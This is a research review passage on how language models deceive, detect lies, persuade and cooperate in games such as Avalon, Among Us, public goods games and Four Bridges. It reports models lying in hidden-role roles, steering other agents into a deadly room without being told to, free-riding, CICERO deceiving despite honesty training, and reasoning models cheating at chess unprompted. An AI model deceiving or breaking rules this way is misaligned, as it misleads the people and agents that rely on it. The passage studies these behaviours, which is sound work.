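Avalon is another hidden-role game, in which Good players try to complete quests and Evil players secretly make them fail. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a small puzzle based on it. Two of five players are Evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and then a quest by Carol and Dave fails. Each pair must include one of the two Evil players, so the fifth player, Eve, must be Good. Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that had been trained to imitate R1 failed to work this out, although larger reasoning models could.

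In full games, four copies of one agent played the Good side and two copies of another played the Evil side. R1 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini played without special help. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, played in a scaffold called ReCon that prompts it to reconsider what others might be thinking. The researchers also built a scaffold, GRAIL, in which a separate program calculates how likely each player is to be Evil and GPT-4.1 handles the conversation. The table shows the percentage of games the Good side won.

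| Good side | Against GPT-4.1 with ReCon | Against R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
| o4-mini | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 with ReCon | 15 | 50 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 with GRAIL | 45 | 70 | 90 |

Averaged over these opponents, R1 won 65% of its games on the Good side, and GPT-4.1 with ReCon won 30%. On the Evil side, GPT-4.1 with ReCon won 75%, R1 won 46% and o4-mini won 36%. In this game R1, a leading reasoning model, was better at detecting deception but worse at deceiving than GPT-4.1 with ReCon, whereas in Among Us reasoning models stood out at deceiving. The models are built on different base models, and with only 20 games per pairing, any single figure in the table could be off by about 20 points.

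The two GPT-4.1 rows use the same model with different scaffolds. Replacing ReCon with GRAIL raised its average from 30% to 68%, about the same as R1's, with less than a tenth as many output tokens. A scaffold can therefore do much of the deduction that would otherwise require reasoning training. GRAIL plays only the Good side, so its probability calculations can't have made the model better at lying.

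Training can also target lie detection alone. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 225 artificial Avalon games to name the Evil players. It identified both in 18 of 25 new games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14. With so few games, the small model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be due to chance, and its gains were less consistent on games between people. Still, developers can apparently improve lie detection without waiting for a better general reasoner.

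### What a win rate hides

In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game in which five Geese do tasks around a building while one Duck tries to kill them. A program checks what players say in discussions against a record of where everyone was. Three frontier models played 270 games, each playing both roles against itself and the other two.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
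|---|---|---|---|
| Games won as Geese | 74.4 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| Geese's false claims about who was where | 11.5 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| Meetings that ejected a Duck who had lied | 58.4 | 80.4 | 86.8 |
| Games won as the Duck | 13.3 | 32.2 | 27.8 |
| Duck's false claims | 19.8 | 24.5 | 22.0 |

GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games as Geese, even though it hallucinated 16.4% of its checkable claims about where players had been. Claude made fewer such mistakes but won less often, probably because its Geese were much worse at voting out a Duck who had lied. If a future version of Claude won 81% of its games, the win rate alone wouldn't show whether it had become better at detecting lies, or only at remembering what it saw or finishing its tasks quickly.

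GPT-5.5 was the best detective, but Gemini won slightly more often as the Duck. All three models lied crudely. Only about 1% of the Ducks' false claims were close to the truth, and the rest flatly contradicted the record. Some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes, because Geese also make them and have no reason to lie. No ordinary chat models played the game, so it can't show what reasoning training contributed.

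Win rates can also be misleading when players break the rules. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where 944 agents played 29,571 matches across four games. In one game, Secret Mafia, agents made so many invalid moves that the rankings partly rewarded outlasting opponents who made errors. The rankings were more reliable in a game about allocating troops and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best agents often relied on scaffolds with a lot of explicit structure, so even a reliable ranking compares whole systems, not just models.

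One alternative to win rates is to test each skill separately. In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) took decisive moments from televised games of Werewolf and asked models what the best player on the winning side had done next. The questions cover skills such as inferring roles, reasoning about deception and choosing persuasive statements. About half of the models scored below 0.50 overall, and reasoning about deception was one of the clearest weaknesses. However, choosing the best statement from a list is easier than thinking of it during a game.

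### Giving less and free-riding more

Games of cooperation test willingness more directly, since they require little skill. Suppose four players in a public goods game have 100 points each. The game doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 200 points, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 100. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute all their points ends with 250.

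In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a single round of this game and of the prisoner's dilemma, 100 times each. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated, without and with reasoning.

| Comparison | Same base model? | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Presumed | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
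| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | Probably | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Yes | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | Yes, same model | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Every reasoning model cooperated less than the version it was compared with, but the drop ranged from a few points to almost 100. In the public goods game, the drop was smallest for Claude, the only model whose two versions have the same parameters. Claude with thinking switched off has still been through reasoning training, so this comparison measures only the effect of extra thinking at answer time.

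When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break its decision in a public goods game into 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. So the steps may have pushed the model towards selfishness as well as giving it more time to think.

Keeping the points is the most profitable choice in a single round, so these results don't show a lack of skill. In a ten-round version, groups of four o1 models ended with an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. When the two models played in the same group, though, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. The models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, so o1 had little reason to build trust.

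*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a less consistent pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, starting each round with 20 tokens, and could join a group whose members reward or punish one another. A player counted as free-riding if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini did so 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, whereas four ordinary models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, never did. Few of these models were built on the same base model.

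OpenAI's o3-mini allows a cleaner comparison, because the researchers ran it at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, so more reasoning evidently doesn't always make a model less generous. But its free-riding rate fell from 7% at low effort to 0% at medium, then rose to 30% at high. At high effort it more often gave almost everything or almost nothing.

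Cooperation also depends on the rules of the game. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 23% of Li and Shirado's public goods games but contributed an average of 14.3 of its 20 tokens in this one. How willing a model is to cooperate in one game is therefore a poor guide to how willing it will be in another.

### Deceiving without instructions

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models deceive when nobody assigns them the role of a liar. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one that is deadly. Only one agent, the informed agent, knows which is deadly. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents who share a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. Anyone in the deadly room loses a point. The prompt instructs agents to maximise their score and describes the informed agent's knowledge as secret, which makes keeping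 quiet a reasonable strategy.

Each of eight models played the informed agent 49 times. Casey and colleagues count withholding the information as deception, and by this broad definition the models deceived in 73% of games. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. The two Claude models usually suggested the deadly room to another agent, and Grok mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent someone there.

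More capable models weren't less willing to deceive. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three OpenAI models, deceived in 90% of games, far more than Terra, the next strongest. A single piece of information could also change a model's willingness to deceive. When all the agents learned that one of them knew which room was deadly, Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0% and Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, though neither model was any less skilled than before. Casey and colleagues suspect that the other agents pressed the informed one to identify itself, so it had to either tell the truth or lie outright, as Grok often did.

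The game is a poor test of skill at deceiving, because the informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of games, whatever it did. It does reveal a weakness in judging what others say. Among agents that received an honest warning, 44% of those that questioned it ended up in the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. Claude Opus 5 questioned 84% of honest warnings. A model that became more suspicious of everyone would catch more liars without getting any better at distinguishing lies from the truth.

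Models can also remain willing to deceive after being trained to be honest. Meta's CICERO reached human-level play in the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate system for strategy. Casey and colleagues cite later work showing that it deceived other players even though Meta had trained it to be honest. Some reasoning models have also cheated at chess against a strong engine without being prompted to, which shows a willingness to break rules more than skill at chess.

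### Whether the skills improved together

Deceiving and detecting deception seem more like two skills than one. Reasoning models were better mainly at deceiving in Among Us, R1 was better at detecting in Avalon, and Saad and colleagues improved detection by training it alone. The strongest evidence against this is the correlation between the two that Olson and colleagues found across models, but generally stronger models could be better at both even if reasoning training improves only one. The different results in Among Us and Avalon also suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the game, and perhaps on the scaffold.

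Persuasion is the hardest of the three to judge, because most of these games measure it only by who wins. The clearest comparison comes from an additional experiment in which Casey and colleagues made an open Qwen model honest in two ways, by steering its internal activity and by further training. At the strongest setting, both versions disclosed the danger or hinted at it in over 90% of games. But only 4% of the other agents questioned the steered model's warnings, compared with 37% for the trained model. Someone still entered the deadly room in 22% of the trained model's games and in none of the steered model's. The steered model's warnings may have worked better because they were longer. Two versions of one model can therefore be about equally willing to tell the truth but differ greatly in how well they convince other models. Trials with people would be needed to show whether people also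 find the longer warnings more convincing.

No game experiment has yet measured all three skills in the same base model before and after reasoning training. Much of the data needed to compare deceiving and detecting already exists. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso included DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in their games, as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and released summaries of all 2,054 games. Comparing the ratings within each pair would show whether reasoning raised both skills or only one. Persuasion would need a separate score, such as how often a player's accusation changes another player's vote.
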